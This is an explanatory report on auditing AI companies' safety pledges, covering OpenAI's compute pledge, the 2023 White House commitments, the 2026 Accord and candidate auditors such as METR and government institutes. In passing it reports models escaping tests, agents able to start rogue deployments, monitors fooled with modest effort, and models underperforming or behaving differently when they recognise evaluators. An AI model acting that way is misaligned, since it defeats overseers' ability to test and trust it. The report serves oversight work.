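# Independent audit of AI companies' safety and public-interest programmes

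## What AI companies promise and what an independent audit could establish

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say publicly that they test their models for dangerous abilities, fund safety research, follow published rules and give money to good causes. Outsiders know most of this only from the companies. In an independent audit, a body with no stake in the result checks a company's statements against the evidence, using a standard fixed beforehand, and reports what it found.

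Most of these companies develop frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so the paper is partly an argument for their own line of work, but its definitions are useful whether or not one accepts that argument.

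### Four kinds of programme

AI companies make their most formal promises in safety frameworks, which are published rules on which risks a company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an early framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it several times since. The original version sorted models into levels of danger and required stronger protection against theft and misuse at each higher level. Companies also write risk reports, in which they argue that they have met their framework's commitments, explaining how dangerous they think their models are and why they consider their safeguards sufficient.

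Other promises concern safety research and staffing. In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of AI systems more capable than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024. A promise like this concerns inputs (people, money, computer time), which are easy to count with access to the company's records, but outsiders don't have that access. Brundage and colleagues therefore list the allocation of computing power among the things auditors should have access to.

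Companies also make pledges to governments. The most prominent current pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026.

Some of AI companies' charitable and public-interest spending has nothing to do with AI. Mullick (2026) reported in *Anthropic joins Big Tech climate coalition* that in June 2026 Anthropic joined a group of companies that pay to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and that the group pledged another $915 million. That pledge covers the whole coalition, so an auditor would need to establish how much Anthropic itself contributed, and then how many tonnes of carbon that money removed.

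### What counts as an audit

In an audit, an outside body (the auditor) checks the stated claims of a company (the auditee) against evidence and fixed criteria, then reports a conclusion. A criterion is the standard the auditor uses to judge whether a claim is true, false or unmet. An auditor cannot check a statement like "we take safety seriously", but can check "an outside body tests every model for 20 working days before release", which contains a claim and most of a criterion.

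Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification from evaluation, which people often confuse, and want auditors of frontier AI to do both. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or characterising a model, a system or the organisation behind it. The distinction matters because the AI industry already has a fair number of evaluators, which test models or safeguards, but rather few auditors. An evaluator that measures how well a model can plan a cyberattack has not yet audited the company. It acts as an auditor when it checks a claim the company has made, for example that its safeguards block requests to plan such attacks.

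How far the result of an assessment can be trusted depends on who does the checking. A company assessing itself has the best access of anyone but also the worst incentives. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. They also point to groupthink, which can happen without bad faith. People who have worked together on a system for a year may fail to imagine how it could go wrong.

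A customer or business partner may also carry out a review. A bank that wants to buy a chatbot sends the developer a questionnaire and tries the product on its own tasks. The bank wants to know whether the chatbot will work for the bank, and it sees only what the developer is willing to show a buyer. It has no duty to share its findings with anyone else, and the next bank has to start over. One argument for audits is that many buyers could rely on the same one.

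Third-party auditors should have an insider's access to a company and no conflicts of interest, but this combination is hard to arrange. Outsiders with no ties to the company tend to see little beyond its public products, and those who get more access often have ties. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work as embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to that of employees. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* points out that Accenture also has a business arrangement with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to enterprises. Neither firm addressed the possible conflict in its press release. The embedded evaluators get more access than Anthropic's customers or most other evaluators could hope for, but the business relationship makes their work look a good deal like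 a review by a partner.

### Three questions

An audit of any of these programmes can ask three things:

1. Did the company do what it said?
2. Was that good enough, by some standard?
3. Did it make a difference?

An answer to the first question doesn't settle the other two, though people tend to treat it as if it does. A recent case shows the difference. In 2023, OpenAI and other companies promised the US government that they would have outsiders test their systems before release. Before OpenAI released its Astra model to the public in September 2026, it gave access to SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do in biology. The answer to the first question is therefore yes, because an outside body tested the model before its public release.

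An auditor has to name a standard before judging whether the testing was good enough. Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for their work, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to SecureBio's own disclosure, quoted by NPR, OpenAI agreed to five. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and in the end had four, which is well short by AEF-1. A defender of OpenAI could fairly reply that the standard comes from the evaluators, who naturally want more time, and that "often" does not mean "always", but would then need to propose another standard.

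Knowing that SecureBio had four days does not tell us whether its testing made a difference. The results may have led OpenAI to tighten a safeguard, or OpenAI might have released exactly the same product without them. Other cases are better documented. Brundage and colleagues report that two government testers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems before release and that the developers then addressed them. This is evidence that outside testing changes products, although the developers' own staff might have caught the same problems soon afterwards.

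Evaluators of social programmes have a vocabulary for this, and a homely example is enough to introduce it. Suppose that a town's fire brigade gives away 1,000 smoke alarms. The alarms are the *output*, what the programme produces. In the year before, 20 house fires injured someone; in the year after, 12 did. That fall of eight is the *outcome*, what changes afterwards. But building rules were getting stricter and people were smoking less, and in a very similar town with no free alarms the number fell from 20 to 14. The second town is an estimate of the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the programme. The *impact* is the part of the change that the programme caused:

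$$\text{impact} = \text{outcome with the programme} - \text{outcome without it} = 8 - 6 = 2$$

Two fires, then, and not eight, and certainly not 1,000. Even the two rest on the assumption that the towns really were alike.

Company announcements are mostly about outputs, such as models tested, papers published and dollars pledged. An auditor can usually confirm these from records. Assessing impact is harder because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the programme. A company may also break a promise and have more impact as a result, if it drops the promised programme and spends the money on something that works better.

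### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 Accord

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made promises to the Biden administration on safety, security and trust. These included internal and external testing before release, protection of unreleased models against theft, and public reporting of what the models can and cannot do. The White House's July fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, presented the promises as a first step, with an executive order and bipartisan legislation to follow. Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023, according to the fact sheet that Longterm Wiki preserves. The companies have kept these promises unevenly.

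Three years later the federal government was still relying on voluntary promises. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Over the summer, several developers disclosed that their models had escaped from tests or broken into other people's systems. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang) signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

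The text fills about a page. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company undertakes to put in place:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as people intend, during training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking into technical systems.
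2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all this and receives the reports of the internal teams and the outsiders.

The third layer matters most here, and its wording is narrow. An outsider is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which presumably means as the company intended, since the company designs the controls. An auditor who kept to that wording could give a clean report on weak controls, as long as those controls worked as designed. The Accord provides for an answer to the first of the three questions, but it sets no standard for the second and does not address the third.

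The pledge also does not specify who may carry out the assessments. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the pledge creates no common auditor and no single testing method, and leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could both honour the pledge through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide them, but the pledge's four points do lack these definitions.

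Nobody can enforce the Accord directly. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism; "morally binding" is Trump's phrase. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes how the Accord could still have some indirect force. Regulators or private parties could bring a deceptive-practices claim against a company that breaks a public promise, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company's departure from its promise materially misled investors. Customers could also write the four layers into their contracts. The first two remedies punish deception rather than weak safeguards, so a company that hired an undemanding auditor and described the arrangement truthfully would probably have little to fear from either.

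On 3 December 2026, after a meeting between officials and the six companies, the White House announced deadlines for the pledge. According to its statement, summarised in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and would aim to have the board committees meet by the same day. These deadlines make the pledge much easier to check, but the auditor is due a month before the standards against which it would presumably judge the controls. If the auditor helps to write those standards, it will later be examining its own work, which is close to a case that Desai warns about. The December statement also changes the auditor's task slightly, to "monitor model safety", which could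 mean testing models without checking the company's claims about its controls.

### Why publication alone is not enough

Under the Accord, the outsider's findings go to a committee of the board. None of the four layers mentions the public. An obvious remedy would be to make companies publish everything so that anyone could check it. If that worked, there would be little need for auditors.

Some safety information should stay secret, however. Developers already withhold the details of how someone might use a model to make a biological or chemical weapon, because a full account would show people how to do it. They also withhold precise descriptions of safeguards, which would help people get round them. Brundage and colleagues add that a company may use its most dangerous systems only internally, where the public cannot test them. They propose following financial auditing, in which an outside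 auditor examines confidential records and publishes a conclusion. For AI, the board and in some cases a regulator would get the full report, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

Much of what companies publish also needs an expert to interpret it. When a developer releases a model, it usually issues a system card, a report that includes test results. NPR found that system cards can give little detail on how the testers got those results. A low score on a test of hacking skill might mean that the model is harmless, that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or that the model detected the test and performed below its ability. A lay reader cannot tell which explanation is right, and an expert often can't either without knowing the exact test conditions and whether anyone left out or softened bad results.

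Publishing is still useful. We know that SecureBio had four days with Astra because SecureBio published that fact, and any reader can compare four days with 20. But only a specialist in biological risk who has seen the test material could judge whether the parts SecureBio cut from its assessment were the ones that mattered, and much of that material should not be posted online.

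## Turning a public promise into a claim that can be checked

Before an auditor asks for a single confidential record, somebody has to work out what the company promised. Companies write promises for people who will read them once, and an auditor has to read them like a contract. Six steps cover most of the work:

1. Quote the promise exactly, with its date.
2. Split it into single claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.
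3. For each claim, fix the quantity, the denominator (what a percentage is a percentage of), the period and the unit responsible for delivering.
4. Name the criterion.
5. List the evidence that would confirm the claim and the evidence that would refute it.
6. Decide how large a shortfall matters.

The last step, choosing a tolerance, has to come before anyone looks at the figures, because an auditor who has already seen them will be tempted to choose one that fits. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power ("compute") is a good practice example because it contains a number and looks precise.

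### The 20% pledge, step by step

In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to "superintelligence alignment", meaning the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. Retellings tend to be looser, and an auditor who worked from the one in a newsletter by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, would be checking a different promise. The newsletter described the new Superalignment team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". This omits "secured to date", so the share seems to include compute OpenAI acquires later. It also assigns the compute to one team, whereas OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected "many teams to contribute".

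The announcement contains at least four claims: OpenAI will use a certain amount of compute; it will use it on superintelligence alignment; a new team under two named leaders will work on the problem; and this work comes on top of what OpenAI already does to make products like ChatGPT safe. Some of these could turn out true and others false. For example, OpenAI could keep the team but give it hardly any compute, or dissolve the team and still use the compute on alignment. OpenAI also said it aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, but it called this a goal and said success was not guaranteed, so failing would not break a promise.

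The denominator decides most of the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and uses 1,500 units over the following four years. Taken literally, the pledge requires

$$0.20 \times 100 = 20 \text{ units}, \qquad \frac{20}{1500} \approx 1.3\% \text{ of all use.}$$

OpenAI could keep its promise with little more than a hundredth of its compute, although many people remember the promise as "a fifth". If OpenAI used 1,500 units in total, a fifth would be 300 units, but 20 could be enough to keep the promise. An auditor who found 60 units in the records would have to report either that OpenAI had delivered three times what it promised, measured against the 20, or that it had delivered only a fifth of what it promised, measured against the 300.

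The period is ambiguous too. A person familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody ever explained whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or one or two per cent at first with the bulk in the fourth year. If the 100 invented units are a yearly capacity, the readings compare like this:

| Reading of the pledge | Units due by July 2027 | Share of the 1,500 units used |
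|---|---|---|
| 5% of the original 100, each year | 20 | 1.3% |
| Very little for three years, the rest in the fourth | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of the original 100, each year | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20% of everything OpenAI uses | 300 | 20% |

An auditor also needs to define the unit of compute. Counting chips, hours of chip time or calculations performed can give different results, because newer chips do more calculations in an hour. The auditor must also establish whether "secured" includes chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. The unit responsible for the promise is best taken to be the managers who allocated compute, because the Superalignment team could only ask for it.

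A workable criterion might be that, by 5 July 2027, OpenAI has devoted to superintelligence alignment at least a fifth of the compute it owned or had under contract on 5 July 2023. The auditor then needs a rule for which projects count. OpenAI supplied much of this rule by listing the research it had in mind, such as using AI systems to help people judge other AI systems, and deliberately training badly behaved models to see whether its tests would catch them. It also distinguished this work from safety work on current products. Many projects will still be hard to classify. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring had added about 20% to its compute costs. That figure is measured against a different total from the pledged fifth, and the monitoring counts towards the pledge only if the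 auditor's rule includes that kind of work.

The auditor would want the purchase and rental contracts in force in July 2023, which give the denominator, and usage logs sorted by project, which give the compute each project used. Kahn reported that OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter and that researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between, so there should also be records of requests and refusals. These would help the auditor distinguish a team that never asked for its share from one whose managers turned down its requests. Published papers show that research took place, but they are poor evidence of how much compute it used.

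The auditor also has to judge how large a shortfall matters, which financial auditors call materiality. If OpenAI used 19 units instead of 20, the difference should matter little. An auditor might call the promise kept at 18 units or more, partly kept from 10 up to 18, and broken below 10. But the tolerance cannot be finer than the measurement. If the doubtful projects could move the total by four units either way, the auditor cannot tell 17 from 20 and has to report that.

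### How the pledge ended

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left, and folded its work into broader research, as Goldman (2024) reported, citing Bloomberg. About 25 people remained on the team. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for more. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

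This is good evidence about the team and weaker evidence about the pledge. The sources were anonymous, but they agreed with one another and with Leike on the main point, and differed only over when the trouble had started. They also used the right denominator. But the team existed for only a little over ten of the 48 months, and at an even pace it would have received only a little over four of the 20 invented units by then. On the 5%-a-year reading, we would therefore expect to hear "nothing close to 20%" even if OpenAI had been keeping its word. The refused requests are more damaging, because a company that meant to spend the compute would presumably have given some to a team that was asking for it.

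In May 2024, a strict auditor would have had to write "not yet due, with strong signs that the company is not on course", because the pledge's four years run until July 2027 and alignment research by other teams counts towards it. OpenAI's compute has grown so much since 2023 that the company may well meet the literal pledge without anyone there trying to, which shows how little it required. An auditor would need the usage logs to determine whether the company has met it.

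### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did a similar exercise on a much larger scale in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used the eight commitments made to the Biden administration to score all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The commitments do not specify what would count as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each linked to a verbatim excerpt. For example, the phrase "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children" became four indicators. They wrote a criterion for each indicator. To get the point for empowering a trust and safety team, a company had to name such a team and show in its documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google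 and Inflection met this criterion.

Wang and colleagues accepted as evidence only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. They read policies, technical reports and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to find more. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement, which was high for yes-or-no questions, to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

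The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for the eight commitments vary even more:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
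| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Testing by simulated attack ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

Two of these averages need qualifying. The 92% is high partly because companies that make no image or audio models automatically received full marks; the eight that do make them averaged 84%. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. Wang and colleagues give the average for protecting them as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their tables. The figures differ because they list Palantir among the companies with zero in one place and give it full marks in the other.

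A zero in this study means that the search did not find sufficient public evidence, not that the company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliges companies to publish anything, and a company that protects its model weights well has some reason not to disclose the details. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that, for each indicator on weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more.

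Full marks can also mislead. Anthropic got the point for a programme to detect insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that one exists, but nobody outside the company checked whether it works. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research based on documents up to the end of 2024, although it had dissolved its Superalignment team seven months earlier. That score is correct by the study's criterion because OpenAI was still doing safety research, but a yes-or-no indicator cannot show a large cut, and none of the 30 indicators covers the amount of compute.

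Wang and colleagues also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Part of that gap arises because Forum membership itself earned companies points for sharing information. This affected two of the 30 indicators, worth about seven percentage points, so most of the roughly 33-point gap remains. Public documents can't show whether the rest reflects better conduct or large companies having more staff to write things down.

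### Reviewing a company against its own safety framework

Someone with access to the company can do better. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how an independent outsider could assess whether a company follows its own safety framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews. The reviewer checks only whether the company did what it said it would. Judging whether the framework is strict enough is a separate job, which Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review.

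The company and the reviewer need to settle who does the review, which information the reviewer may use, how to assess compliance, what to disclose, what happens to the company's plans if the reviewer finds a breach, and when reviews take place. The wording of the promise matters most for the choice of assessment method.

The simplest method is to grade each commitment as it stands, for example as compliant, partly compliant or noncompliant. Outsiders can follow the result easily, but the reviewer has to interpret vague commitments, such as deciding how much feedback is enough when a company promises to "solicit internal and external feedback" on a report. A more thorough method is to translate each commitment into an objective and then into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that a reviewer can check are in place. In a mock example from Homewood and colleagues,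 the objective is that the company's written argument for a model's safety stays accurate after release. The controls include two named staff members who monitor the argument, a quarterly review of possible threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each objective and records any deviations.

Reviewers can also grade a company's processes on a maturity scale. For a commitment to forecast when models will reach danger thresholds, level 1 means the company makes few forecasts or none. At level 3, a common target, it has a fully described process, follows it consistently and uses the forecasts in management decisions. At level 5, its forecasts are consistently as good as those of the best human forecasters. Homewood and colleagues think this is probably more than a compliance review needs.

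The company, or a firm it hires, identifies or designs the controls before the review begins, and can easily design ones that the company already passes. For example, a list with two names on it satisfies the control about monitors even if neither person monitors anything. A reviewer should therefore first ask whether having every control in place would meet the objective. Otherwise, the review has the same gap as the White House Accord, which only requires an outsider to find that controls are "operating as intended".

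The other choices can leave a review without consequences. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewer sees only high-level information such as organisation charts and board minutes, the company publicly acknowledges that a review took place, and no finding delays development or release. A company could learn from such a review that it had broken its framework, release its next model on schedule and truthfully announce that it had undergone a third-party review. In the most demanding version, the company has a review every year, publishes a summary and holds back certain steps in development or release until it complies in key areas. Anyone who reads that a company "has had a compliance review" needs to know which version it was.

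### Promises too vague to break

Some wording leaves a reviewer with nothing to test. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 framework, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions. Anthropic complies whether it consults 50 experts or none. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework as "speculative".

The reviewer can first look for internal documents that state the commitment more precisely. If there are none, the reviewer can agree on a definition with the company, which takes time, or report that compliance cannot be determined. Homewood and colleagues also suggest that reviewers list the commitments that need sharper wording, and that companies replace optional clauses with if-then commitments. Anthropic could, for instance, name the test results that would oblige it to consult outside experts. Wang and colleagues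 similarly want governments to have each commitment specify from the start what evidence would show that a company had kept it.

A reviewer who cannot determine whether a company kept a promise should tell the reader why, and should not write "compliant". Either the promise is worded so that nothing could break it, and the company should rewrite it, or the reviewer did not get the records needed to test it, and the company should provide them.

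One objection to this precision is that a company that expects to be audited against its exact wording has a reason to make vaguer promises. OpenAI drew criticism in May 2024 partly because its superalignment promise included a specific figure. If it had promised only "substantial resources", Kahn's sources could still have complained, but nobody could have compared their account with a figure.

An auditor can avoid rewarding vague promises by reporting them as "not auditable" and counting them in the result. Suppose company A makes 20 precise promises and keeps 16, while company B makes five precise promises, keeps them all, and adds 15 vague ones. If the auditor leaves out the vague promises, B scores 100% and A scores 80%, which gives other companies a reason to imitate B. If the auditor reports all 20 promises for each company, B no longer looks better, because A has 16 kept and four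 broken, while B has five kept and 15 not auditable.

This only partly answers the objection. A company that doubts it can keep a promise will still prefer to word it vaguely, because a verdict of "not auditable" is less embarrassing than "broken". The verdict will discourage this only if somebody who matters to the company, such as a large customer, an insurer or a regulator, treats an untestable promise as no promise.

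In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, on terms that fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the plan of one assessor, Apollo Research, to publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. Apollo has split its work into four claims: that training did not reward models for subversion, that models do not resort to subversion under tough tests, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

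These claims are much better than "our models are safe", but they still need work at the fifth and sixth steps. One clear case would refute the claim that no model has attempted subversion, but no search can fully confirm it, so Apollo will have to report how much activity it examined and how likely its methods were to catch an attempt. "Detectable" needs a specified detection rate, because catching nine attempts in ten might be enough for one purpose and far too few for another.

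A precise promise can also be kept in a way that disappoints people. An October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general gave the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, a year to appoint one director who did not also sit on the company's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, grades this as meeting the minimum requirements but not the intent, because only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are not also on the company's board. An auditor should record the promise as kept. If two directors are too few for real independence, the critics' objection is to the number the agreement required.

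## Which institutions could do the auditing

Auditors of frontier AI do not have the professional exams, licences or regulator that financial auditors have. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledged that few outside organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that they had no common technical standards. More organisations have entered the field since then, but there are still few to choose from.

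Candidate auditors include specialist evaluators, most of which are nonprofits; commercial testers, consultancies and certification firms; government institutes; and outside raters who grade companies mainly on what they publish. They can be compared on technical skill, legal power to demand evidence, staff and funding, independence from the AI companies, and track record. No candidate does well on all five. The specialists who best understand the models have no legal power to demand evidence, and most of the governments that could give themselves that power haven't done so.

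### Specialist evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has the strongest public record of work inside AI companies. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, and it had 20 employees when TIME published *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* in 2024. METR did not claim to be an auditor in its early years. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it called its early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI informal pilots and said it had no formal agreements on access.

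METR's recent work comes much closer to auditing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors its agents, and disabled or fooled the monitors "with modest effort".

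METR has also acted as an auditor, not only as an evaluator, by publishing criticism of a company's risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration".

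The same work shows how little power METR has, since it has access only because Anthropic agreed to it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

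METR depends on AI companies less than most candidates do, though not as little as its funding suggests. On its website, METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Critics worry more about its social ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, partly because METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant that close to a client would probably have to step aside. But SE Gyges wrote in September, before the November findings, which are good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic in public. Friendship could still influence which questions METR's staff think to ask, and that would be much harder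 for an outsider to notice.

METR is also small. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That is a large sum for METR, which a year earlier was seeking about $5 million for each main line of work, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Anthropic raised $30 billion, more than 400 times as much, in a single funding round in February 2026.

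Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag for *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, leaving some things unreviewed. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, a standard six people could hardly meet. Both objections are right about an audit of a whole company but have less force against an audit of one claim. METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration,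 which drew on staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data, shows how much a small team can do with a narrow question.

The other specialists have a narrower scope. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or work against the people who use them. SecureBio, which specialises in biology, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters reports that SecureBio, unlike METR, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so evaluators described as "independent" can have quite different degrees of independence even at the same company.

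Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies how models behave and how to test them. In August 2026 it reported that models behave differently depending on who the user seems to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user. An auditor who didn't know this could rerun the company's tests, get the same scores and wrongly conclude that the model behaves that way with everyone.

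### Consultancies, certification firms and commercial testers

Capacity is much less of a problem for large commercial firms. Accenture had nearly 780,000 employees in 2025, and UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products from batteries to fire doors, had around 15,000. But few of these people can assess a frontier model. Accenture is doing its work at Anthropic through Faculty, a British AI company it bought. Faculty will evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses and assess whether they behave as intended, but the partnership is at an early stage, so outsiders have little to judge it by.

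Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Accenture's size helps it avoid dependence, because Anthropic accounts for only a small part of its revenue, while a small nonprofit could lose most of its work if a single developer withdrew access. But a bad report about Anthropic would make it harder for Accenture to promote Anthropic's tools to its clients.

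Certification firms know how to test whether a process on paper also exists in practice, which is most of what a compliance review needs. Schellman, whose chief executive criticised the vagueness of the White House Accord, certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It certified Anthropic in January 2025. The standard covers whether a company has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects problems. The certificate itself is weak evidence of safety, because a company could meet the standard by following a documented process and still release a dangerous model.

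UL Solutions has worked in product safety for more than a century. It tests thousands of products against detailed written standards that experts have agreed on. Frontier AI does not yet have such a standard. AEF-1, the evaluators' own set of minimum conditions, mostly governs how evaluators work and doesn't define a safe model. Until somebody writes that definition, a firm like UL Solutions can contribute its discipline but can't say much about whether a model is safe.

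Vals AI is a small company that ranks models using test questions it keeps private. It could quickly audit the scores in a developer's announcement by checking whether they hold up on questions the developer has never seen.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models before release. Government testers take no fees from developers, and they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, which private evaluators mostly can't. Developers have fixed problems that the two bodies found, which is a better record than most private candidates can show.

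Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model or a document. Their budgets differ greatly. By 2025 the British institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one, then called the US AI Safety Institute, although nearly all the companies it tests are American. METR has since raised several times that amount in half a year.

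Government auditors who are independent of the companies still answer to politicians. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, and Rubio-Licht (2026) notes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the Trump administration does not accept that AI presents the kind of risks the industry warns about. A government that takes this view can cut its institute's budget or narrow its work without disputing any of the institute's findings.

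An institute can test more models by delegating, but this brings back conflicts of interest. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that in February 2025 the American institute chose Scale AI as the first outside body to test models on its behalf. Scale AI's main business was selling training data to AI developers. Four months later Meta, one of those developers and a likely auditee, bought 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive.

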